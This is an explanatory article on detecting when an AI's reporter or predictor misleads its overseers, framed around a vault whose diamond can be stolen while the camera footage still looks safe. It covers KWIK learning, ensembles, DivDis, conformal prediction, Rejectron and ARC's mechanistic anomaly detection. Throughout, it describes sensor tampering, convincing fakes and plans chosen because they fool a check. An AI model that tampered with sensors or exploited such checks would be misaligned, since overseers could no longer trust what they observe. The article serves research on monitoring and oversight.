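The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a remainder that measures disagreement. For the coin flip, the total is 1 bit and each mapping has an entropy of 1 bit, so the remainder is 0. In the other state, where the mappings confidently disagree, the total is also 1 bit, but each mapping has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of disagreement. The remainder is also the average amount of information a label would provide about which mapping is right. It makes sense to ask a person about the second state but not about the coin, because nobody can predict how the coin will land.

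### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, made the idea precise in a framework called KWIK learning, after the initials of the title. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is assumed to be true, and then repeats these steps:

1. The environment picks an input. It may pick the most awkward one available.
2. The learner gives an answer or outputs "don't know".
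3. If it answers, the answer must lie within a tolerance ε of the truth. One larger error fails the whole run, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
4. If it outputs "don't know", it sees the label for that input. The total number of "don't knows" must stay below a fixed bound.

The inputs don't have to come from any fixed distribution, so a KWIK guarantee would survive the distribution shifts that defeat most other methods.

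Suppose there are four hypotheses about what "the diamond is safe" means, and the labels contain no noise. The labels so far come from quiet nights and one burglary, in which a thief broke the vault door and took the diamond. All four hypotheses fit these labels. Three new states then occur.

| New state | Diamond is on its pedestal | Footage shows it on its pedestal | Diamond is inside the building | Vault door is locked |
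|---|---|---|---|---|
| The emergency lights come on | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| A jeweller cleans the diamond in a workshop upstairs | not safe | not safe | safe | safe |
| A thief has come through the roof and left a good fake | not safe | safe | not safe | safe |

Suppose the owner means "inside the building". In the first state all four hypotheses agree, so the learner answers "safe" without asking anyone. In the second they disagree, so it outputs "don't know". The owner says "safe", which eliminates the first two hypotheses. In the third state the remaining two disagree. The owner inspects the pedestal and says "not safe", which leaves only the right hypothesis.

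The same argument works for any finite number n of hypotheses. The learner outputs "don't know" only when at least two of the remaining hypotheses give different answers. At least one of them must be wrong, and the label eliminates it. After n − 1 eliminations only one hypothesis is left, so the learner outputs "don't know" at most n − 1 times. It also never answers wrongly, because it answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and the true hypothesis is always one of them.

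The argument holds only if the labels are correct. If the owner had judged the third state from the footage, they would have labeled it "safe", which would have eliminated the right hypothesis and kept "vault door is locked". The learner would never have asked again, and it would have called the diamond safe after every burglary through the roof.

A learner can ask far fewer questions if it starts with a good set of hypotheses. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one patron always starts a fight unless a particular other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons, a learner that memorised the outcome for every possible group might have to ask about more than a million groups. There are only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so a KWIK learner asks at most 379 times.

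A KWIK learner can also handle some infinite sets of hypotheses. Suppose a quantity is a weighted sum of three numbers with unknown weights, and we have seen that (1, 1, 1) gives 3 and (1, 0, 0) gives 1. The input (0, 1, 1) is new, but it equals the first input minus the second, so its value must be 2. The two observations don't determine the value of (0, 0, 1), so a KWIK learner outputs "don't know". An ordinary regression might settle on the weights 1, 1 and 1, which fit both observations, and predict 1 without any warning. In the paper's example the weights are 1, 2 and 0, so the true value is 0. With d unknown weights and exact observations, a KWIK learner needs to output "don't know" at most d times.

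### What the guarantee costs

These bounds grow quickly for more realistic concepts. With random noise in the observations, the known upper bound for d weights and tolerance ε is about d³/ε⁴ questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a linear function of 4,096 activations and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 700 trillion questions. A learner might need far fewer, but the bound gives no practical assurance.

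"The diamond is safe" may well be a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold: the diamond is in the building, it is genuine, nobody unauthorised has a key, and so on. Li, Littman and Walsh note that a KWIK learner may need to say "don't know" on the order of 2 to the power n/2 times to learn a conjunction over n yes-or-no variables, which is about a million times for 40 variables. For the same 40 variables, a learner that is allowed mistakes can answer "not safe" whenever it is uncertain and make at most 41 mistakes, all of them false alarms. But it improves only if somebody notices each false alarm, which means checking its "not safe" answers, including the correct ones, and there is no limit on how many of those there are.

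For some simple concepts, no finite number of questions is enough. Suppose the diamond is safe when the temperature is below some unknown threshold. The next temperature can always fall between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be unsafe, and then the learner will have to ask again.

KWIK learning also relies on the realizability assumption, that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this one of the framework's main problems, because the actual universe is too big to be one of the learner's hypotheses. If the assumption is false, all the remaining hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer. A KWIK learner can discover that the assumption is false when a label eliminates its last hypotheses, but it only receives labels after it outputs "don't know",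 which it doesn't do while its hypotheses agree.

Li, Littman and Walsh left open the case where no hypothesis is true. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), Szita and Szepesvári allowed the best hypothesis to have some error and found that learning can become substantially slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels in that framework may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if every hypothesis is linear.

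### Bayesian classifiers and ensembles

In KWIK learning, a single remaining hypothesis can prevent an answer by disagreeing with the others. A Bayesian classifier instead weights each hypothesis in proportion to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the labels seen so far. It then returns the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

If two hypotheses fit the labels equally well, the labels never change the ratio of their weights. Suppose the prior favours the human simulator over the direct translator by 99 to 1, perhaps because the simulator is simpler. When a thief leaves a good fake, the Bayesian classifier returns "safe" with probability 0.99. It has combined its prior with the evidence correctly, but its confidence comes from the prior, since the labels don't favour either hypothesis. The disagreement score is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the weights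 were equal.

The prior must also give some weight to the right hypothesis. In the MIRI talk this becomes a "grain of truth" assumption. If Q is the learner's prior and P is an ideal prior, then for some number k and every mapping f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

In the example, P would put all its weight on the direct translator, and k would be 100. A cautious learner could then ask a person whenever a hypothesis with a weight of at least 1/100 disagrees with the others. The talk reports early results suggesting that a learner can do well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behaviour, at least in some settings. The assumption allows Q to be badly wrong about which mapping is likely, but it still requires the right mapping to be among the hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues similarly note that a Bayesian classifier for the tank photos would need a variable for whether light level matters, and that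 choosing the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset, so engineers sample some of them. One method, dropout, runs the same input through a network several times, switching off random units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Another, the deep ensemble, trains the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights and compares the answers.

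The members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong for the same reason. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A standard classifier can learn to recognise the drain, and then do worse on untreated patients, who are the ones that need the diagnosis. Training ten such classifiers doesn't help much if the drain is the easiest feature to learn, since all ten are biased towards it.

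Linear probes are an extreme case because fitting one with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so ten probes with different starting points end up practically identical. If we had built an ensemble from the early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues, trained only on affirmative sentences, its members would have agreed almost perfectly while ranking negated sentences backwards. Training each probe on a different random sample of the same sentences would vary them a little, but no sample would contain a negated sentence.

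More data of the same kind can make the problem worse. In the example with three weights, once the learner has seen the values of three independent inputs, it never outputs "don't know" again, however strange the next input is. If the quantity really is a weighted sum, that confidence is justified. If the weighted sum was only a good approximation on ordinary inputs, the learner still makes errors but no longer outputs "don't know".

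### Training hypotheses to disagree

If ordinary training keeps finding the same solution, one can train models to find different ones. Lee and his co-authors give the example of classifying cows and camels when every labelled photo shows cows on grass or camels on sand, so "cow" and "grass" fit the labels equally well. Their method, DivDis, also uses unlabelled photos from the place where the classifier will be used, and these include cows in the desert.

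DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each a separate classifier on top of shared layers. Every head has to classify the labelled photos correctly. A second term in the training objective pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled photos towards statistical independence by minimising their mutual information, the amount that one head's prediction reveals about another's. The objective doesn't simply reward disagreement because two heads could give opposite answers on every unlabelled photo while relying on the same feature.

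Suppose that each combination of animal and background appears in a quarter of the unlabelled photos. A head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds agree on half of these photos, and one head's prediction does not help predict the other's, so their mutual information is 0. Two heads that always agree have a mutual information of 1 bit, and so do two heads that always disagree.

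A person chooses between the heads by labeling the photos on which they differ most. Lee and colleagues usually trained two heads and used 16 labels, though in some experiments a single label was enough. On Waterbirds, a test in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, DivDis improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by over 15%. When the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting beat two methods that used 128 labels to adjust an existing network.

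DivDis was built to select one head, but a check could use the disagreement between heads as its score and pass high-scoring cases to a human. The check would depend heavily on the unlabelled data. If only one photo in ten thousand showed an animal on the wrong background, the correct pair of heads would have a mutual information of about 0.9985 bits, against 1 bit for two identical heads, so training to minimise mutual information would barely favour the correct pair. DivDis therefore works best when the heads should disagree on many of the unlabelled cases, but the worst failures in the vault may be rare or may never have happened.

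Asking about the most ambiguous cases can also go wrong. *Reliable prediction*, an online essay on predicting people's answers, warns that a learner that chooses its own questions may ask "weird" ones that aren't informative. One remedy is to ask only about cases that a realistic model of the questions would produce. DivDis mostly avoids this problem because it picks from real examples.

Work from 2026 has tried to do without data from the new setting, or to extend the idea to larger models. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads on satellite and aerial images, blurring each image with a probability of 30%. The heads are trained to classify the clean images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones. This requires only ordinary data, but it assumes that blur is a good stand-in for whatever will be unfamiliar later.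 For example, heads that disagree about blurred photos of a diamond might still agree about a sharp photo of a fake.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a training method that overcame the preference for simple features on a small image task but stopped working on more complex tasks. The next approach was to penalise similarity between models directly, but this did not appear to help language models, despite many variations. Training only on difficult examples either led to the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or picked up misleading correlations. These results concern the language models themselves. Probes are small and take little compute to train, so diverse probes on a fixed network might be easier to obtain. Still, the results suggest that a method that works for telling cows from camels may not work on larger problems.

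### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with a single mapping and returns a set of possible answers with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose the mapping returns a probability that the diamond is safe, and people have labelled 19 states not used to train it. Each state's score is 1 minus the probability the mapping gave to the correct label. If the highest of the 19 scores is 0.6, the set for a new state includes every label that would score 0.6 or less.

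If the mapping gives "safe" a probability of 0.97, "safe" scores 0.03 and "not safe" scores 0.97, so the set contains only "safe". If it gives "safe" a probability of 0.5, both labels score 0.5 and both go into the set. The system should then pass the state to a human.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the 20 states were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new state's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It is the highest at most one time in 20, so the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the mapping is bad, but a bad mapping produces larger sets.

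Exchangeability is only slightly weaker than assuming that all the states come independently from one distribution, as Taylor and colleagues point out, and it fails when the inputs change in response to the system. Spammers, for example, change their messages once a filter is running. In the vault, the search procedure picks plans because their predicted footage looks good, while the 19 labelled states were ordinary. If the mapping is the human simulator, a good fake gets a probability of 0.97, the set contains only "safe", and the 95% guarantee doesn't apply.

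Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over states. If 100 of a million states were invalid, a method that was wrong only on those 100 would still have a 99.99% success rate. Taylor and colleagues also consider a 95% success rate insufficient, because a single error could be very harmful.

### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

The strongest positive result comes from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), which studies what a learner can guarantee when the inputs it meets in use come from a completely different distribution, or from an adversary who knows everything about its classifier. For example, a classifier for lung scans trained before 2019 would meet scans showing COVID-19. Any guarantee requires letting the learner abstain, because an adversary could otherwise find one error and repeat it. The learner also needs to see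 the new inputs, though not their labels.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training inputs.
2. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of them, abstain on every input where the two disagree, and return to step 2 with the inputs that are left.
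4. When no such classifier exists, use h for everything that remains.

The error bound follows because the classifiers in step 2 include the true concept. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining inputs, the true concept would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm stops after at most 1/ε rounds and never abstains on a training input, so it seldom abstains on new inputs that resemble the training inputs.

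Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of the new inputs, n the number of examples from each, and d the VC dimension of the class of classifiers. The theorem holds for any P and Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

- the share of inputs from Q that the learner answers wrongly is at most 2ε*, and
- the share of inputs from P on which it abstains is at most ε*,

where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

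The theorem doesn't require P and Q to be similar, but it assumes that the true concept is in the class, that the class has finite VC dimension, and that an input's correct label is the same in training and in use. For any labelled set, the learner must also be able to find the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors, which is often computationally hard.

By this formula, a class with d = 10 needs about 440,000 labelled examples, and as many unlabelled ones, to keep errors on Q below 10% and abstentions on P below 5%. A linear classifier on 4,096 activations has d = 4,097 and needs about 260 million. The paper proves that, for some classes, every learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples, so for those classes no algorithm can avoid a steep rise in the number of examples as ε shrinks.

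The theorem doesn't limit how often the learner abstains on new inputs. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the training inputs, it may abstain on all of them. Abstaining is sensible for a check, but a vault that never gets an answer under new conditions isn't very useful.

In the vault, the guarantee would also have to cover very rare errors. Even with d = 10, the formula requires about 900 billion labelled examples to guarantee an error rate below one in ten thousand. At any achievable ε, the theorem still allows a single disastrous plan among many harmless ones. But if a search procedure produces so many plans exploiting the same flaw that they make up a large share of the new inputs, Rejectron has to abstain on most of them. This is an advantage over checks that look at one state at a time.

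Goldwasser and colleagues tested this kind of attack on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, found one misclassified image of each letter, and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image by slightly changing one pixel. These copies made up half of the new inputs. SelectiveNet, a neural network with a built-in option to abstain, had an error rate of about 77% on this mixture. It abstained on only 24% of the images, close to the 21% for ordinary letters. The simplest version of the new approach trains a second classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, and abstains on those that clearly look new. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the new inputs and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet did very well when the new inputs were capital letters, so the new approach matters mainly against an adversary or a sudden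 cluster of similar cases.

The theorem doesn't apply to a mapping that takes footage as input, because a good fake and the real diamond can produce identical footage. It might apply to a mapping that takes the predictor's internal state as input, if that state differs between the two cases.

### When the right concept is missing

KWIK learning and Rejectron both assume that the right concept is among the hypotheses. Bayesian classifiers and ensembles also need this for their disagreement to be informative. Even a small violation of this assumption has a large effect on Rejectron. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η, no learner can guarantee that both its error rate on new inputs and its abstention rate on ordinary inputs stay below √(η/8). If η is 0.01%, this limit is about 0.35%.

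The concept may also be impossible to express in the AI's variables. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a coarse AI that predicts society without representing anyone's individual beliefs. Suppose such an AI represents only the average mood of a neighbourhood, and we want a mapping for "this person is happy". Every hypothesis is then a function of the average. For a grieving person in a cheerful neighbourhood, the hypotheses that fit the labels may all return "happy". Diversity training cannot produce a hypothesis that uses the person's own mood, because the AI has no variable for it.

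If the training labels include some grieving people, the outcome depends on how the learner treats noise. A learner that assumes noise-free labels finds two people with the same average but different labels, which eliminates every hypothesis and reveals the problem. A learner that allows for noise estimates that, say, 95% of people in cheerful neighbourhoods are happy, and treats the rest as randomness. Its hypotheses all agree on 0.95, so the disagreement score is 0. But anyone who talked to the person could remove the uncertainty, so it isn't random. The line between epistemic uncertainty and randomness therefore depends on which variables the learner has, and what it treats as chance may be a fact it can't represent.

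Forecasters who use simulations have met a similar problem. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) discusses ensembles of weather, climate and economic models. Running one model from many slightly different starting points handles uncertainty about the starting point well if the model's equations are right. If they are slightly wrong, the spread of the ensemble becomes misleading over time. Thompson and Smith also see no clear reason why combining several imperfect models should give the right probabilities. They write that a model is "always blind to things it does not contain".

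Forecasting tasks can be weather-like or climate-like. In weather-like tasks, a forecaster makes the same kind of prediction hundreds of times and can compare the forecasts with what happened. In climate-like tasks, there may be only one forecast and no record to check it against. Concept mappings can be divided the same way. Engineers can measure how well disagreement predicts errors on ordinary nights in the vault, because there are many of them. A new kind of attack is closer to a climate-like task, so those measurements are weak evidence of how well disagreement will predict errors during one.

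The vault is in some ways an easier case than the neighbourhood, because a predictor that foresees tampering probably contains the information a mapping needs. The right mapping could still be missing from the hypotheses, for example if they are all linear probes and the network encodes the diamond's location nonlinearly. Engineers can make this less likely by widening the hypothesis class, but a wider class leaves more hypotheses that fit the labels. A KWIK learner will then output "don't know" more often, and Rejectron needs more examples as d grows.

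Thompson and Smith still see a use for models outside the conditions they were built for. A model can't forecast what it doesn't contain, but it can detect when it has entered a region it never explored or when its outputs are abnormal. Their real-time forecasting systems then show a "purple light" to warn users not to interpret the forecast as usual. This is a form of OOD detection applied to the model's internal state, and it could catch some cases in which all the hypotheses agree. It would not catch the case of the grieving person, because the average mood in that person's neighbourhood is ordinary.

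## Mechanistic anomaly detection

Comparing hypotheses only helps if the right concept is among them. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need a list of hypotheses. It identifies how the predictor produces good-looking footage in a set of trusted cases, then checks whether the predictor produces the footage in a new case the same way. Paul Christiano proposed the idea in a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He hoped it could also serve as the translation itself. If every theft changes why the diamond appears on camera, then "the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason" could stand in for "the diamond is safe", and nobody would have to find the diamond among the predictor's variables.

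### Abnormal inputs and abnormal mechanisms

Christiano's definition uses a function f, which runs the AI model on an input x and returns a number describing the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera. On the trusted dataset D, f(x) varies around its average, E[f], and some mechanisms inside the model produce that variation. For a new input x*, a detector has to estimate how much of

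f(x*) − E[f]

comes from those usual mechanisms. Anything left over comes from something new.

Suppose f is the sum of three activations, a, b and c. On trusted data, a and b average 0 and usually lie between −3 and 3, while c is always 0. Two new inputs both give f = 10.

| New input | a | b | c | Part of f from the usual mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar cause, much stronger than usual | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 out of 10 |
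| A new cause | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 out of 10 |

A detector that measures distance in the activations would flag both inputs, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection flags only the one with the new cause. Mechanistic anomaly detection would also ignore a strange value in a fourth activation that has no effect on f. Real networks rarely split into separate terms like this, and much of the research problem is finding a substitute for them.

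Christiano notes that a model can handle an ordinary input abnormally and an outlier normally. Footage of the vault under red emergency lights is unusual, but the diamond still appears in it because light reflects off the diamond into the camera. A good fake produces ordinary footage for a new reason.

One of his toy problems, set in the Game of Life, shows that everything about a case can be familiar except the mechanism. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that change according to fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally by one cell every four steps. Sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75) report whether a cell is alive. In every training case where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled the 50 cells between them. In the new case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart, so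 the usual explanation for the delay doesn't apply.

### The swapped diamond and the perfect replica

To explain why the footage shows a diamond, Christiano asks how this particular set of weights, run on these inputs, produces such a specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from several cameras fit together, and the object keeps its position and shape over time. He sets aside the other explanation, that training made the predictor match reality and the diamond was really there.

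Suppose the explanation for why successive video frames match is that the cameras pick up photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Between two frames, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake. The picture doesn't change, but the second frame now matches the first because the robber studied the diamond's appearance and built an object that reflects light the same way.

A harder case is a replica with every atom in the right position. Christiano argues that the normal explanation doesn't apply even here, although the arrangement of atoms is the same before and after. Normally the arrangement persists because the forces between atoms undo small disturbances. Here it survived an enormous disturbance, and only because somebody engineered it to. He therefore thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond and still make it appear on camera for the normal reason. If so, he finds it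 plausible to define any action that preserves the normal reason as not stealing the diamond.

This works for theft, but it makes the definition depend on the diamond's history. An owner who cared only about what is on the pedestal might accept the replica. The machine that vaporises and rebuilds the diamond every day would presumably be flagged too, although people have no settled view on whether that diamond is safe.

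### Scoring a case by the least favourable explanation

A real explanation would have many parts, because the diamond can appear safe in several ways. Even if people keep tampering out of the trusted data, the predictor may still give tampering a small probability, so the best explanation of its predictions will include it. Nobody has labelled which parts are good, so Christiano's algorithm considers every plausible way of dividing them into good and bad.

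1. Find an explanation for why the diamond usually appears safe on the trusted data. In the simplest case, this is a list of separate reasons with probabilities p₁ to p_N.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of the effect due to bad reasons, such as tampering.
3. Call a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect, which means that the probabilities in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
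4. For a new case in which the diamond appears safe, find the plausibly good set that explains the smallest share of the effect. That share is the score, and a low score is suspect.

Because the bad reasons make up less than ε, the set of all truly good reasons is plausibly good. The score is a minimum over all such sets, so it cannot exceed the share that the good reasons explain. A case entirely due to tampering therefore scores 0, even though nobody specified that tampering is bad.

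Suppose ε is 0.001 and the diamond can appear safe for three reasons. There are two vaults, one that often has thieves and one that almost never does.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Busy vault: probability | Busy vault: score | Quiet vault: probability | Quiet vault: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody disturbs it | 0.90 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| The AI stops a thief | 0.0995 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| A thief tampers with the sensors | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |

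In the busy vault, a plausibly good set must have a total probability of at least 0.999. "Nobody disturbs it" and "the AI stops a thief" have a total probability of 0.9995, so a plausibly good set can leave out tampering. Without the stopped thief, the total is at most 0.9005, so every plausibly good set includes the stopped thief. The algorithm correctly flags tampering and does not flag the stopped thief.

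In the quiet vault, the reason "nobody disturbs it" reaches 0.999 alone. A plausibly good set can therefore leave out both of the other reasons, so the algorithm flags the stopped thief as well as tampering. Changing ε doesn't help, because below 0.0005 every plausibly good set has to include both rare reasons, and tampering passes along with the stopped thief.

With separate reasons like these, the algorithm simplifies to flagging a case if its reason accounts for no more than ε of the effect on trusted data. It still tests for rarity, but of mechanisms rather than inputs. A plan that could succeed in more than one way gets an intermediate score. For example, if the diamond's appearance under some plan is 60% due to nobody disturbing it and 40% due to tampering, the score is 0.6.

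The rule also raises false alarms when the normal explanation consists of many small parts. Christiano imagines a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, with ε set to one in a billion. Any one kind then looks like tampering, so if each case depended on a single kind, the algorithm would flag every ordinary night. He considers this manageable, either by making ε smaller, which requires cleaner trusted data, or by having the AI produce a mix of plans whose reasons match the normal mix. Leaving out one kind would then remove only a billionth of the effect.

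The algorithm also needs a restriction on what counts as a set of reasons. Christiano wants choosing a set to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can accept or reject individual cases. Otherwise, for any new case, someone could define a "reason" that covered every trusted case but excluded the new one, so every new case would score 0.

### New ways of achieving a good outcome

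The main objection to mechanistic anomaly detection is that it may flag harmless events because they are unusual. If the trusted data from a vault contain no robberies, the detector may treat a clever new defence that stops a thief with as much suspicion as tampering, even though the predictor correctly represents that the defence works. Christiano raised this problem himself, describing it as a detector that may work too well.

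In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Vaniver argued that the important cases are typically ones where a good outcome happens for a new reason, because people want advanced AI to do new things, such as curing a cancer that nobody has cured. There is no earlier cure to compare the new one with, so it can't work for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient's health can have a new cause, as long as the patient appears healthy for the normal reason. A new drug is acceptable if it makes the patient well and the patient then looks well on camera in the usual way.

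This reply seems right, but it requires the detector to divide the chain of causes at "the patient is healthy", allowing anything new before that point while requiring everything after it to be normal. The algorithm above has no way to find that point.

Christiano gives two reasons why the method could be useful even without a solution. An AI may be able to use strategies that no human understands while the last part of the chain, from the diamond to the camera, stays the same. And in some applications it is acceptable to flag everything new and give it extra oversight. Neither helps much if the new cases are the ones where people most need an answer.

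### Using two sensors to locate the diamond

Christiano's proposed solution is to add a second sensor and look for the point where the causal histories of the two sensors normally meet. With only a camera, any point on the causal chain that ends in the picture could be the one people care about. Suppose the pedestal also has a pressure plate. Whether nobody comes or the AI stops a thief, the diamond is safe, and this causes both a good picture and a good reading on the plate. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the picture and the reading are still good, but not because the diamond is safe.

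The detector still considers only explanations that cover at least 1 − ε of the trusted data, but they must now explain why the two sensors agree. An explanation must also account for each sensor separately in the new case. Among those that meet both conditions, the detector picks the one that explains the least of the agreement in the new case.

Suppose the AI stops a thief in the quiet vault. To account for the picture and the reading separately, the explanation must include the link from "the AI stops a thief" to "the diamond is safe". It already includes the link from "the diamond is safe" to the agreement between the sensors, because that link explains nearly all the agreement on trusted data. The explanation therefore accounts for the agreement in the new case too, so the detector does not flag the case as an anomaly.

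The explanation has to include how tampering with the sensors affects the picture and how it affects the reading. But it can leave out how tampering makes the two agree, because this accounts for almost none of their agreement on trusted data. If a thief tampers with the sensors, the explanation doesn't cover the resulting agreement, so the detector flags it.

This approach separates the two rare cases, which no choice of ε could do. But it finds whatever the two sensors have in common, which may not be the diamond. If a thief leaves a fake with the right appearance and weight, the picture and the reading both come from the object on the plate, as they do on any ordinary night. The detector might then find "an object that looks and weighs like the diamond is on the plate" and let the fake pass. Christiano says the real world offers a much richer set of relationships than two sensors do. He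 also said the approach depends on how explanations work, and set it aside until that was clear.

### Two candidate definitions of "explanation"

ARC prefers to define an explanation as a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity using assumptions that may later need correction. The most important is the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, discusses it in an interview with Filan (2023). ARC hopes that a formal theory of such arguments would provide a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

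Mathematicians use arguments of this kind for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 being prime were independent events, both would be prime for about one n in 190. This estimate falls slowly enough as n grows that there should be infinitely many pairs, though nobody has proved this. Unlike a proof, the argument can change with new information. For example, n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, so the two events are related. Correcting for this and similar patterns raises the estimate by about a third.

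For a neural network, such an argument could estimate how the averages, variances and correlations of the activations change from one layer to the next. ARC calls this cumulant propagation. Suppose one activation is the sum of two earlier ones, a and b, with variances 9 and 1 and a covariance of 2. Its variance is

9 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 14.

The terms are parts of an explanation. If we leave out the variance of b, the rest still accounts for 13/14 of the total. The ε algorithm needs choices of this kind, and they are why the two-sensor method refers to links from a variance to a covariance.

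The other candidate is causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, then uses interchange interventions to replace the activations that shouldn't matter. If the behaviour persists, the hypothesis explains it. For example, if one replaced whatever the predictor computes about robbers on an ordinary night with its values from other ordinary nights, the predicted footage would hardly change. On the night of the swap, the same replacement would change the predicted footage, since the fake is there only because of the robber. Researchers can already run this test, which is an advantage over heuristic arguments. However, like interchange intervention accuracy, its results depend on which replacement inputs they choose. In its post, the Alignment Research Center expected both definitions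 to run into similar difficulties.

### Could the normal explanation cover a theft?

Ramana Kumar objected in the discussion of the post that an explanation of the predictor's circuits may not match what people mean by the normal reason. A group of circuits might behave like object permanence on the trusted data without being about objects, and could then produce the same footage when somebody has stolen the diamond. Vikrant Varma gave a more concrete version, in which the predictor has an alien notion of object permanence and a very capable robber exploits the difference between that notion and the human one.

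Christiano replied that the detector considers every sub-explanation that fits the trusted data, so it only needs one that doesn't also cover the theft. He asked what the robber would be doing in such a case, and which circuit would naturally cover both that and the ordinary nights. He hadn't found an example and tentatively believed none exists. But his failure to find one is weak evidence, because nobody can yet say exactly what counts as an explanation.

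Kumar also argued that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, but the proposal seems to define "knowing" in a way that rules this out. Christiano answered that one can look for cases where people would naturally say that a model distinguishes two mechanisms, but no heuristic argument distinguishes them. One could also avoid the word "knows" and look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors without any heuristic argument revealing it. If ARC ever builds the detector, people can test it on real examples of tampering. So the approach is falsifiable, but most of these tests first require a definition of "heuristic argument".

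Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that a detector capable of judging the AI's reasons would need a detector of its own. Christiano replied that there is no second AI. The detector searches for an explanation, and checking a proposed explanation is much easier than finding one. If this is right, nobody has to trust the search process.

### The missing definition

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the full plan about a 0% chance of working, compared with the 10–20% he says his colleagues usually gave. He thinks the central difficulty is deciding what an explanation should explain.

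If you type "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The full reason involves American history, which isn't inside the network, so an explanation has to treat this as a brute fact about the training data. But then someone could also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, and the detector would find nothing. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given. Preferring deeper explanations doesn't solve the problem either. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing any theory that connects them, and a search for the deepest explanation could use all its resources working out the theory of gravity.

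He also worries about explanations that refer to goals. For example, we expect food on the shelves because the shop has competent employees whose job is to put it there. An explanation of a complicated world will have to refer to goals in this way. But "a very competent AI has the goal of showing a diamond on camera" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

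In a 2026 reply under the same post, ARC accepted much of this as a criticism of its earlier plan and described a different one. ARC now aims to explain everything about a system that is purely computational, such as a network playing chess by fixed rules. Earlier, ARC would have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact. Now it expects to calculate from a network's weights how much losing the queen reduces the network's chance of winning against a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out many games. ARC allows brute facts only for data from the outside world, and prefers the simplest ones. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

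The new plan also has a clearer mathematical form, an estimator

G_m(X | π),

where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the computing budget and π is the explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of about the same size that helps to answer almost any question about the network. This removes the need to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. It is also a much more ambitious goal, as the reply acknowledges. On goals, the reply agreed with Matolcsi that if an AI builds another AI to do the job, nothing guarantees that the new one will be aligned.

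### The nanobot defence

Matolcsi's main example against mechanistic anomaly detection itself is a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm, which shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. No nanobots appeared in the trusted data. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would group this defence with the ordinary nights in that data and still exclude tampering.

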